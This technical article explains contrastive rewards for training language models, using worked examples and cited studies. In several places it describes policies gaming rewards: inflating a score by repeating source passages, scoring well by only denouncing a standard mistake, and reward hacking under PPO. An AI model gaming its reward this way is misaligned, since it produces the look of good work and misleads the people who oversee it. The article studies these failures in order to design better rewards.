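# Contrastive rewards: scoring a model's answers against plausible wrong alternatives

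## What a contrastive reward is and where it is used

A contrastive reward is a training signal for a language model. It measures how much better a piece of the model's output fits the correct answer than it fits a plausible wrong one. Researchers use such rewards to train models that solve mathematics problems, describe charts or find objects in pictures. They also use similar comparisons to train models that grade other models' work.

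Suppose a model is asked what a coat cost before a 20% discount brought its price down to $80. The right answer is $100. A plausible wrong answer is $96, which comes from adding 20% of $80 back on. The model writes that $80 is 80% of the old price, so one should divide by 0.8. To score that text, a second model (or a second pass through the same one) takes the question and the text and computes the probability of each answer. It might give 0.60 to $100 and 0.05 to $96. Another attempt contains only the point that discounts lower prices, so the coat must have cost more than $80. This is true, but it fits both answers, and each gets a probability of 0.30. A reward based only on the probability of the right answer would give the second attempt half as much as the first, while a contrastive reward, which compares the right answer with the wrong one, would give it zero because the two are equally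 probable.

### The score

The text a model produces for a prompt, including any reasoning, is a *completion*, and the model in training is the *policy*. The *reference* is the answer or item that counts as correct, here $100. A *distractor* is a wrong alternative to it, such as $96. A *fit score*, S(y, a), is a number for how well completion y matches or supports answer a. The general form of the reward is then

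R(y) = S(y, a⁺) − mean of S(y, a⁻)

where a⁺ is the reference and the mean runs over the distractors a⁻, however many there are. This difference is the *margin*. If the fit score is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability, the first attempt at the coat question has a margin of ln 0.60 − ln 0.05, or 2.48, and the vague one has a margin of 0. An attempt that adds the 20% back on, and so leaves 0.05 on $100 and 0.70 on $96, gets −2.64.

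The *candidate share* is the reference's probability divided by the total probability of the reference and the distractors. For the three attempts, it is 0.92, 0.50 and 0.07. The margin and the candidate share can move in opposite directions. Adding a far-fetched second distractor, say $64 with a probability of 0.01, raises the first attempt's margin to 3.29 but lowers its candidate share to 0.91.

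A fit score can measure something other than the probability of an answer. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Perception via Anchored Description for Reasoning Segmentation*, train a model to locate the object that a question refers to in a picture. The model also writes a caption for the object, and CLIP, an older model that scores how well text matches an image, compares the caption with the object's region and with the whole picture. The reward is 1 if the caption matches the region better and 0 otherwise, regardless of the margin. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, reward a model for enlarging the right part of an image. Their reward is the logarithm of twice the candidate share, with one decoy region as the distractor. Doubling the share makes the reward zero when there is a tie. Without the doubling, the reward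 could never be positive, and the model would have a reason to stop using the zoom tool.

### Where the reward enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on people's preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human choices between completions and train a *reward model* on them, which gives any completion a numerical score. Finally the policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy towards higher scores. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of itself from before this last step. (The literature calls that copy the "reference model". It has nothing to do with the reference answer.)

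A *judge* is a language model that scores completions or chooses between candidates. In the common setup that Lambert describes, the judge receives judging instructions, a user's question and two completions, then chooses one completion or returns a tie. Developers use judges to evaluate finished models and, increasingly, to produce the preference data that people used to supply. In a contrastive reward, the judge often only has to identify which of several items a completion describes.

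Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a check. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, distinguishes between matching the output against a known answer, running generated code against tests, and checking that the output follows a formatting rule. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This works well for mathematics and programming but less well for most other subjects, because a correct answer in free text can take many forms and a simple matching rule misses some of them.

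Whatever its source, a raw reward is hard to interpret alone, because a pass on an easy question means much less than a pass on one that the policy nearly always fails. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by sampling several completions for the same prompt and scoring each relative to the others. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that this removes the need for a critic, a separate network that estimates the expected reward and is typically as large as the policy. GRPO computes each completion's *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean reward from the completion's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The optimiser makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

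Suppose the policy answers the coat question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct completion gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four were right, each correct completion would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero, so the reward provides no learning signal for that prompt.

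Any part of a reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the advantages, which is important for contrastive rewards. That part is the same for every completion in the group, so it shifts each reward and the mean equally. For example, adding 5 to all four rewards raises the mean by 5 and leaves the advantages unchanged.

### Why designers add a wrong alternative

It is easiest to see why a distractor is useful by looking at a reward without one. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) try to extend RLVR to questions whose answers no simple rule can check. They replace the final answer in the policy's completion with the reference answer, then average the probabilities that the policy assigns to the reference's tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Good reasoning should make the right answer more probable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM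 Reasoning* (2026) compares several such scores and favours the log-probability of the reference, partly because the plain probability of a long answer is close to zero.

Scoring on the reference alone does not detect when text raises the probability of wrong answers as much as that of the right one. The vague completion, for example, leaves 0.30 on "$100" and 0.30 on "$96". After a completion that sets up the correct equation and stops there, the scoring model might put 0.25 on "$100", 0.05 on "$96", and much of the rest on unfinished expressions such as "80/0.8". Reference-only scoring would favour the vague completion, 0.30 to 0.25, and GRPO would push the policy towards vagueness. Scoring by the margin reverses the order, because the margin is 0 for the vague completion and 1.61 for the other.

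Yu and colleagues address part of this problem. They point out that the probability of the reference also depends on the question and the reference itself, since some answers are easy to guess without reasoning. They therefore subtract the probability the reference has without any reasoning and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1, which makes scores from different prompts easier to compare. Within a GRPO group, though, the subtracted number is the same for every completion, so apart from the clipping it cancels out, and the vague completion still scores higher. A distractor's fit score varies with the completion, so subtracting it can change the order.

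A description can also be accurate without distinguishing its subject from similar ones. A caption that says a line "fluctuates but rises overall" is true of many charts. A grader who compares it only with the correct chart will find nothing wrong. The problem shows when three similar charts are placed beside the correct one, because the caption gives no way to tell them apart.

A contrastive reward protects only against the wrong answers included as distractors. A completion that rules out $96 but leaves $90 open gets full credit if $90 is not among them.

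### Three comparisons that share the name

Papers use "contrastive" for at least three different arrangements, and a result about one may not hold for the others. They differ in who sees the wrong alternative.

In a *target contrast*, the scorer compares one completion with a right target and a wrong one, as in the coat example. The policy normally writes its completion without seeing the distractor. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LineupRL*, train a policy to caption line charts. The policy sees only one chart. A judge that training leaves unchanged then sees the caption and four data series, including the one plotted in the chart, and has to pick the series the caption describes. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, stay closest to the general form. Their fit score is how much a reasoning step raises an answer's log-probability,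 and they subtract the mean score for four wrong answers from the score for the correct one. They use the result to label reasoning steps as training data for a reward model, so it affects a policy only indirectly.

When one model both writes an answer and scores it, it may see the wrong alternative only while scoring. In Helm and Gurevych's method, the policy chooses a region of the image, receives the enlarged view and writes its answer. The training code then swaps in a decoy region and uses the policy's own weights to recompute how probable that same answer would have been. Yang and colleagues' captioning reward fits the pattern less closely. Its comparison item is the whole picture, which the policy sees from the start and which contains the correct object. The picture stands in for "everything else in the scene" more than for a wrong answer.

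An *option contrast* puts the distractors in the prompt. The policy reads a multiple-choice question and picks an option, and the reward is 1 if the pick is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward doesn't subtract a score for the distractors, which instead affect the policy's choice by attracting completions with faulty reasoning. Unlike with a target contrast, the policy can earn the reward by guessing, or by ruling out implausible options and choosing among the rest. Blind guessing succeeds half the time with two options and a tenth of the time with ten. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) use the term *spurious reward* for a reward given when the policy reaches the correct final answer by flawed reasoning. To avoid this problem, the developers of two large reasoning models, Kimi k1.5 and Seed-Thinking-v1.5, dropped multiple-choice questions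 from training or rewrote them as open questions. Guo and colleagues object that this discards wrong answers that experts wrote to catch particular misconceptions, and they try to improve the distractors instead.

In a target contrast with a judge, the judge can still guess. Even with an empty caption, it can pick the right series out of four a quarter of the time. The policy isn't shown the options, so it can't eliminate wrong ones.

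A *response contrast* compares a completion with other completions for the same prompt, and has no wrong target. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the phrase "contrastive rewards" in this sense in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*. Before reinforcement learning starts, they sample several responses to each prompt from the starting model and score them with the reward model. During training they subtract the mean of those scores from the score of each new completion. Unlike the subtracted term in the margin, this mean does not depend on the new completion, so it lowers the scores of all completions for a given prompt equally and does not help distinguish specific answers from vague ones. The resulting reward indicates whether the policy has improved on its starting point.

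By this standard, much ordinary training is contrastive. Mroueh proves that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to a weighted contrast between the correct and incorrect completions in a group, and the advantages of +1.73 and −0.58 in the four-completion example are the weights. Other methods make the contrast explicit. *ReNCE* (2026) takes the highest-scoring completions in a group and raises the share of each against the rest. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, 2026) analyses training on pairs of one success and one failure from the model's own attempts. In all of these methods, the policy or its starting model writes the alternatives, but the policy doesn't see the other completions while it writes each one. The reward model or checker scores each completion separately, and the comparison happens in the arithmetic afterwards. The alternatives may also be correct, since Shen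 and colleagues' baseline responses are whatever the starting model produced.

A single training run can use more than one of these comparisons. Zhang and colleagues reward a caption according to whether the judge can find its series among the distractors, which is a target contrast. They then subtract the mean reward of the other captions sampled for the same chart, which is a response contrast. GRPO does something similar, but it includes each caption's own reward in the mean and divides by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, Zhang and colleagues' method gives the successful caption +1 and each of the others −0.33.

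## What the difference between two fit scores rewards

In a target contrast, a completion earns credit only for what survives the subtraction. If the fit score is the log-probability of an answer given question q and completion y, the margin with one distractor is

M(y) = ln p(a⁺ | q, y) − ln p(a⁻ | q, y) = ln [p(a⁺ | q, y) / p(a⁻ | q, y)]

The difference between two fit scores is a log-likelihood ratio, so it depends only on how many times more likely the reference is than the distractor. If a mention of dollars doubles the probability of both $100 and $96, it adds ln 2 to each score and leaves the difference unchanged.

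Bayes' rule shows what tends to cancel. It gives p(a | q, y) = p(y | q, a) p(a | q) / p(y | q), and putting this into the margin for both answers leaves

M(y) = ln [p(y | q, a⁺) / p(y | q, a⁻)] + ln [p(a⁺ | q) / p(a⁻ | q)]

The factor p(y | q) has dropped out. It is the probability of the text regardless of the answer, so it covers most of what makes a text fluent, on topic and conventional in style. The first remaining term is the evidence in the completion, meaning how much more likely this text would be if the answer were $100 than if it were $96. The second is how much more likely $100 is than $96 given the question alone. GRPO cancels this second term, and Lee and colleagues remove it by counting only the change that a reasoning step makes.

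A real scoring model only approximates this. Its probabilities for answers given text may not be consistent with its probabilities for text given answers, and style cancels only if it shifts both answers' scores equally. A confident tone might raise the score for $100 more than the score for $96 because $100 is a round number.

The difference between two fit scores can still depend on length, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, and a ten-token answer usually scores lower than a two-token one. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026), which uses a margin to check what a model has learned from fine-tuning, therefore averages over the answer's tokens. Where possible, it also draws the distractor from a question about the same relation and with the same type of answer, so that a model gains nothing by knowing only that the answer is a date. The problem is worse when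 the sum runs over the completion's own tokens. The reward in *CTRL-RAG* (2026) measures how much a key document raises the probability of each token in the policy's answer, and a policy could inflate the total by repeating passages from the document. *CTRL-RAG* addresses this with length normalisation and a significance threshold.

The choice of distractor determines what else cancels. Sordoni, Dziri and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* for models that learn to match two views of the same thing, such as two altered copies of an image. If the wrong matches are random, the ideal score captures everything one view x reveals about the other, but if they all fit some partial view x′, it captures only what x reveals beyond x′. If every distractor for the coat question is a dollar price above $80, a completion earns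 nothing for establishing that the answer is one too.

Subtraction can also remove information the designer wanted to keep. *Contrastive decoding* generates text by subtracting the token scores of a deliberately weakened pass from those of a normal one. In image tasks, the weakened pass might get a noisy copy of the picture, on the theory that whatever it still scores highly is guesswork. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested three versions on questions about whether an object was in a picture. The weakened passes still carried most of the information about which objects were there, so subtraction largely cancelled it. With the noisy-picture version, what remained was no better than chance at separating false "yes" answers from true ones. Adding the same constant to every question's score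 gave 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for ordinary decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods.

That control is worth copying. A constant would cancel out under GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward, but a designer can instead shuffle the distractor scores among completions and train again. If the policy does equally well, the distractors contribute nothing.

### Three completions and two rankings

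Suppose the policy writes three completions for the coat question. Completion A divides $80 by 0.8. Completion B says only that the old price must have been higher. Completion C warns against adding 20% of $80 back on, then divides $80 by 0.2 and arrives at $400. The scoring model might give these probabilities:

| Completion | p($100) | p($96) | ln p($100) | Margin | Candidate share | ln p($100) + half the margin |
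|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, specific | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 2.48 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| B, generic | 0.30 | 0.28 | −1.20 | 0.07 | 0.52 | −1.17 |
| C, only rules out $96 | 0.02 | 0.0005 | −3.91 | 3.69 | 0.98 | −2.07 |

The reference alone ranks them A, B, C. The margin cuts B's credit for vagueness, as intended, but puts C first. After C, $100 is forty times as likely as $96, and it makes no difference to the margin that both are almost certainly not where the completion is heading. The candidate share has the same fault, because with a single distractor it rises whenever the margin does. (Training on preference pairs can go wrong in a similar way, with the gap between two responses widening while both become less likely.)

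Adding the reference's log-probability to half the margin restores the order A, B, C. With these numbers, any weight on the margin below about 0.75 keeps that order. Above 0.75, C overtakes B, and above 2.8 it also overtakes A. The weight can also be too small. The earlier completion that set up the right equation and stopped, with probabilities of 0.25 for $100 and 0.05 for $96, scores higher than a vague one with 0.30 for each only if the weight exceeds 0.11. The usable range depends on the probabilities, so a designer has to find it on real completions.

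Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*, used the same mixture to make a model's captions distinguish an image from a similar one. Their fit score runs in the other direction, as the log-probability of the caption given an image. People shown one of these captions and two images picked the right image 89.0% of the time, compared with 74.6% for ordinary captions. On harder pairs, they picked correctly 74.1% of the time with the new captions and 52.5% with ordinary ones, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In that test, the log ratio had more than twice the weight of the plain log-probability. Too much weight on the ratio produced rare words and broken sentences, including one with "green green green", because the ratio doesn't reward fluency. Vedantam and colleagues applied the mixture only while generating captions. Their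 initial experiments with it as a training objective brought no significant improvement.

A designer can also set a floor on an answer's probability. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022), which subtracts a weak language model's scores from a strong one's, had the same problem with single tokens as the one with C. Absurd tokens scored high because the weak model gave them even lower probabilities than the strong model did. Conversely, obviously correct tokens scored low because both models gave them high probabilities. The method therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. If $400 had a probability of 0.90, a similar floor of one tenth for answers would reject C, because its probability of 0.02 is well below the cutoff of 0.09.

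A floor can account for all of an improvement credited to the contrast. In a captioning test by Bendre and colleagues, 57.4% of captions from plain sampling named an object that was not in the picture. The rate was 57.2% with the noisy-picture contrast, which includes a floor, and 53.4% with the floor alone. Always taking the most likely token lowered it to 50.0%.

### When the distractor is too easy

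Now replace $96 with an answer that no completion makes plausible, such as "Tuesday", and suppose the scoring model gives it a probability of 0.0001 every time. The margin becomes

M(y) = ln p(a⁺ | q, y) − ln 0.0001 = ln p(a⁺ | q, y) + 9.21

This is the reference-only reward plus a constant, which GRPO then removes, so the second scoring pass uses extra compute without affecting training. The three completions get 8.70, 8.01 and 5.30, which puts them back in the order A, B, C. B is again rewarded for vagueness, because a remark that makes $100 more likely no longer also makes the distractor more likely.

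The candidate share does worse because its values, 0.9998, 0.9997 and 0.9950, leave A and B almost tied. GRPO's rescaling amplifies these differences into advantages of +0.74, +0.67 and −1.41, but it amplifies any noise in the scores by the same factor. If a judge picks the more probable candidate, all three completions get a reward of 1 and the group provides no learning signal.

An easy distractor can make the output worse when the log ratio has a large weight. Vedantam and colleagues found that a randomly chosen second image made their captions less relevant and less grammatical. When the images are similar, the two probabilities stay close and the ratio makes modest corrections, but when they are unrelated, the ratio can outweigh the term that keeps the caption sensible.

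### Margin, candidate share or a single pick

The margin has no upper or lower limit. Halving the distractor's probability adds 0.69 whether it falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.0004 to 0.0002, although the first change greatly affects which answer wins and the second hardly does. Small probabilities are also easy to misestimate by a large factor. If C had given $96 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.0005, its margin would have been 3.00 instead of 3.69.

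That sensitivity is useful when the reference itself starts out improbable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* points out that a reward equal to the probability produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the reference. A reward equal to the log probability still increases substantially when the probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand. When the starting probability is reasonably high, the two rewards should behave alike.

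The candidate share stays between 0 and 1. With one distractor, it equals 1/(1 + e^(−M)), an S-shaped curve that is steepest at a tie. A small increase in the margin M raises the share by 0.25 times that increase at a tie, 0.07 times at A's position and 0.02 times at C's. A policy that has already separated the two answers therefore gains little by pushing them further apart. Lee and colleagues get a similar effect by rescaling their raw scores, which run from about −3 to 3, and applying the same curve before training on the results. Treating the candidate share as the probability that a completion is right requires further assumptions.

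Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, give the best evidence for a bounded curve, though they apply it to a contrast between responses, the difference between the reward-model scores of a new response and one from the starting model. When they trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on the raw reward with PPO, an algorithm that uses a critic, the reward kept rising while the responses got worse. After one pass through the data, a judge preferred the trained model to its starting point in 0.1% of comparisons, after adjusting for length. With the bounded reward, the judge preferred the trained model in 70.8%. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic for large rewards to destabilise. Bounding the reward also doesn't change the ranking, so C still has the highest share.

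Taking the logarithm of the share gives something in between. With K candidates, counting the reference, the logarithm of K times the share is at most ln K. Helm and Gurevych's zoom reward is the case K = 2, so a completion can earn at most 0.69, however clear the enlarged view is, but can lose an unlimited amount.

A judge's pick is the crudest of these rewards and the easiest to obtain, since it requires no access to probabilities. If the judge always picks the more likely candidate, A, B and C all get 1, and B's lead of 0.02 counts as much as A's lead of 0.55. If the judge instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the average reward equals the candidate share, but B's reward from a single pick is close to a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.50. Averaging sixteen picks reduces that to 0.12 but requires running the judge sixteen times. Neither kind of judge can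 reject C unless "none of these" is among the choices.

### The same subtraction in economics

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related subtraction under the name *peer prediction*, which aims to pay people for honest judgements when nobody can check the answers. If two workers are paid whenever they agree, both can label everything "good" and collect the full payment without looking. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solved this for two-way labels by paying for agreement on the same item minus agreement on different items. Workers who always answer "good" agree in both cases and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Suppose instead that half the items are good and each worker judges correctly 80% of the time. They agree on a shared item with probability 0.68 (both right 0.64, both wrong 0.04) and on different items with probability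 0.50, so honest work earns an average of 0.18 per item.

In *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) write the rule for any score S as S(same item) − S(different items), the same form as the margin. If either worker ignores the items when reporting, the expected payment is zero. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) describes a general version that pays each participant the mutual information between the two reports, which measures how much one report reveals about the other.

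Researchers have begun to use these rules on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) score an answer by how much it raises the log-probability that a small "expert" model gives to another model's answer. The baseline is the log-probability without the scored answer, so there is no distractor. They used pairs of high- and low-scoring answers to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even with an expert of only 0.135 billion parameters.

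Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, stay closer to the original rule. They ask a judge whether two texts come from the same source, then subtract its rate of "yes" on mismatched pairs from its rate on true pairs. When they altered texts to fool the evaluation, this score still separated faithful texts from problematic ones with an AUC above 0.70. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random faithful case above a random problematic one, so guessing would score 0.5.) Judges that rated quality directly fell to between 0.54 and 0.67.

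Robertson and Koyejo's result also gives some support to the discrete pick. The difference between the two rates estimates a bounded measure of shared information, and *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) proves that the best possible judge for that measure answers only yes or no. For unbounded, logarithmic measures, Robertson and Koyejo show that certifying each further unit of information can take exponentially more samples in the worst case.

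The proof that honesty pays applies to a contrastive reward only if the distractor resembles the "different item" in the payment rule. Shnayder and colleagues assume that items are identical in advance, apart from what the workers observe, and that observations of different items are independent. The workers must not know which items will count for the bonus and which for the penalty. Dasgupta and Ghosh also rule out collusion and require workers to be right at least half the time. Later versions relax some of these assumptions. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) lets the items differ but still assumes that observations of them are independent. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (2026) lets a worker's report on one item depend on the others, but still assumes similar items. Qiu and colleagues first assume that all the models share the same prior beliefs, then show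 that a large and varied pool of models is enough for an approximate guarantee.

A hand-picked distractor fails most of these conditions. The designer chose $96 because of its relation to this question and to $100, so it is neither independent nor an ordinary item. An empty completion can therefore have a nonzero score. If the scoring model gives $100 a probability of 0.20 and $96 a probability of 0.10 before reading any completion, an empty completion scores ln 2, or about 0.69. Subtracting this head start is easy, but predictability is harder to deal with. A policy that never sees the distractors can still learn to anticipate them if they are all made the same way. If the distractor is always the standard mistake, denouncing that mistake raises the score, as it did for C.

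The margin also no longer measures mutual information. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) shows that a common contrastive estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information when the wrong matches are not drawn independently. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) proves that an estimate can still be a lower bound with harder alternatives, drawn from a restricted set around the current item. But a single wrong answer that an expert wrote for one question is not drawn from any such set. This hardly matters for ranking completions within a group, but it means the margin can't be reported as an amount of information.

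One clear benefit of giving up the proof is that hand-picked distractors can remove the reward for answers that don't distinguish similar things. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule works for more than two labels only if seeing one label makes every other label less likely for the other worker. Similar labels break this condition, because someone who sees an ape should expect a colleague to say "monkey" more often than usual. Two workers can then earn more by calling both animals "ape". They agree more often on shared items and lose little on the randomly chosen penalty items, most of which show neither animal. In peer-grading data from online courses, Shnayder and colleagues found that the condition held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Their corrected rule treats positively correlated labels as agreement, so workers who merge similar labels can earn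 as much as honest workers but no more. If a monkey is the hand-picked distractor for an ape, a description that fits both equally well has a margin of zero.

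## Scoring reasoning by how it shifts the probability of right and wrong answers

Most rewards that score reasoning by the probability of an answer use only the reference answer. Some of these already work well, and a contrastive reward has to outperform them to justify the extra work it requires.

### Rewards that use only the reference

RLPR, VeriFree and log-probability rewards all replace the policy's final answer with the reference and use the probabilities of the reference's tokens. RLPR averages these probabilities because their product depends too heavily on the least likely token. If a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five but moves the mean only from 0.54 to 0.55. A single low probability may only mean that the policy was about to use a synonym. When Yu and colleagues trained on the product instead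 of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. RLPR also subtracts the score the reference gets without any reasoning, and removing this step lowered accuracy by only 2.7 points. Since that score cancels out under GRPO, the benefit of subtracting it probably comes from the clipping, which gives zero to any completion that leaves the reference no more probable than it was without reasoning.

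VeriFree, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the probability of the whole reference answer as the reward, and a log-probability reward uses the logarithm of that probability. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* explains that VeriFree has the same expected reward as ordinary RLVR but removes the randomness of sampling an answer. Suppose that after some reasoning, the policy has a 0.60 chance of giving the reference answer, "$100". An exact-match check samples one answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, which averages 0.60, while VeriFree gives 0.60 every time.

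Because the policy computes its own reward, VeriFree also trains it in two ways at once, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes. The first makes a piece of reasoning more likely if its reward exceeds the mean for the other completions in the group. The second trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. This second kind of training is therefore strongest after reasoning that already made the reference answer likely.

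Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) works differently because it scores the policy's final answer. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, sample 16 solutions to each question. For each solution s, they compute the probability of the answer a that the policy gave and the probability of the reference a⁺. The reward is the average probability of the reference, giving more weight to solutions that make a likely:

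CER(a) = Σ p(a | q, s) p(a⁺ | q, s) / Σ p(a | q, s)

Suppose there are only two solutions to the coat question. The first gives $100 a probability of 0.9 and $96 a probability of 0.05. The second is muddled and gives them 0.3 and 0.6. The answer $100 then scores (0.81 + 0.09)/1.2, or 0.75, and $96 scores (0.045 + 0.18)/0.65, or 0.35. The wrong answer gets about a third of full credit because the solution that favors it still gives $100 a probability of 0.3.

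Xiao and colleagues report a real case with almost the same scores. The question is how many positive multiples of 7 below 1000 end in the digit 3, and the reference answer is 14. That answer scores 0.752, the wrong answer 13 scores 0.313, and 94 scores 0.00004. They attribute the score for 13 to its closeness to 14, but the formula doesn't include numerical distance. The score depends on whether the solutions that make 13 likely also make 14 likely, so a plausible mistake can receive substantial credit. A contrastive reward with 13 as a distractor would instead penalise a completion for making 13 likely.

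CER gives some credit to wrong answers and correspondingly less to right ones. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the probability of an exact match, so both rewards average 0.60 in the two-solution example. The two rewards can still train the policy differently, because the policy update treats each CER score as a fixed number even though it depends on the policy.

### How well these rewards track correctness

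Yu and colleagues tested RLPR's score against human judgement. They sampled eight responses per prompt, had annotators mark each one right or wrong, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematical prompts that had both right and wrong responses. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in reward checks (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), the score reached an AUC of about 0.90 on the general prompts. A rule-based verifier reached 0.61, and a language model trained as a verifier reached 0.69. On mathematics the rule-based verifier reached 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

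The rule-based verifier's AUC of 0.61 reflects its rigid matching more than the merits of probabilities. For a verifier that only passes or fails answers, the AUC is (1 + r − w) / 2, where r and w are the fractions of right and wrong answers it accepts. If the rule-based verifier never accepted a wrong answer, an AUC of 0.61 would mean that it recognised only 22% of the right ones. The responses also came from a model that hadn't been trained on RLPR's score, so the test can't show whether the score stays accurate once a policy is optimising it.

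In training, the advantage over rules is much smaller. Yu and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on four general tests from 44.9% to 56.1% with RLPR, against 54.7% with a rule-based reward. Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on general questions, and it averaged 48.7% with CER and 47.6% with rules. With mathematical training data, rules were ahead by 0.1 points. *GeneralThinker* (Piao and Park, 2026) compared a log-probability reward with a right-or-wrong reward on the same mixed data. The log-probability reward averaged 31.49% on mathematics and science, against 31.48% for the right-or-wrong reward, and 36.37% against 34.56% on general tests. Probability-based rewards seem to help mainly where rules reject good answers.

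VeriFree did worse than the rule-based reward in comparisons by Yu and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, but about as well as a right-or-wrong reward in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. Gupta and Joshi warn that published scores for the same method differ when papers use different graders, so small gaps between papers mean little.

These rewards can be too low when the model words a correct answer differently from the reference. If the reference answer to "Is quantum physics deterministic?" is "No", a policy that was about to write "Quantum physics is not deterministic" may give the word "No" a low probability. Gupta and Joshi point out that VeriFree inherits this weakness from exact matching, and that adding equivalent answers to the reference helped only slightly. RLPR's average reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. CER handles paraphrases better because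 it checks for solutions that support both wordings. Xiao and colleagues sampled 16 answers to the quantum question, in ten different wordings, and all 16 earned a positive reward.

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* also trains models on long answers, in this case mathematical proofs, where VeriFree's reward is so close to zero that the policy learns almost nothing. The log-probability reward does improve the policy's predictions of the proofs, but in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting. The model did no better than one trained on the proofs without reasoning. Before training, longer reasoning tended to come with a lower log-probability for the reference proof, so the reward initially favoured shorter reasoning. Penalising short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse.

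The log-probability reward also teaches a policy to keep some probability on every plausible answer, because the logarithm penalises confident mistakes heavily. This lowers accuracy when answers are sampled. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward on MATH, a set of competition problems, solved 44.2% of problems when it sampled its answers, compared with 55.4% for the same model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. When the models always took the most likely token, they solved 56.8% and 55.9% respectively. Using one of the plausible wrong answers as a distractor would give the policy an incentive to lower that answer's probability.

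### How CPMI adds wrong answers

Contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI), the method of Lee and colleagues, scores individual steps of a solution. Researchers often label steps by *Monte Carlo estimation*. A model continues the solution from a given step several times, and the label is the fraction of these continuations, or *rollouts*, that reach the right answer. CPMI replaces the rollouts with a calculation on answer probabilities:

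CPMI(s) = [ln p(a⁺ | q, s) − ln p(a⁺ | q)] − mean of [ln p(a⁻ | q, s) − ln p(a⁻ | q)]

Here s is the step. The first bracket is the *reference term*, and the mean subtracted from it is the *distractor term*.

Suppose the question alone gives $100 a probability of 0.20 and $96 a probability of 0.10. The step "$80 is 80% of the old price, so divide by 0.8" changes these to 0.60 and 0.05. The reference term is ln 3, or 1.10, and the distractor term is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the step scores 1.79. The step "the old price must have been higher" changes the probabilities to 0.30 and 0.28. Its reference term is 0.41, which would count as progress under a reference-only score, but its distractor term is 1.03, so its CPMI score is −0.62.

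Subtracting the starting probabilities matters more here than in GRPO because Lee and colleagues pool the steps of 80,000 solutions into one dataset, whereas GRPO only compares completions for the same prompt. Without the subtraction, every step would score higher on questions whose reference answer was already likely. As written, though, the formula conditions on the question and the current step but not the earlier steps, so a step such as "now divide by that number" would look uninformative even if it was useful in context.

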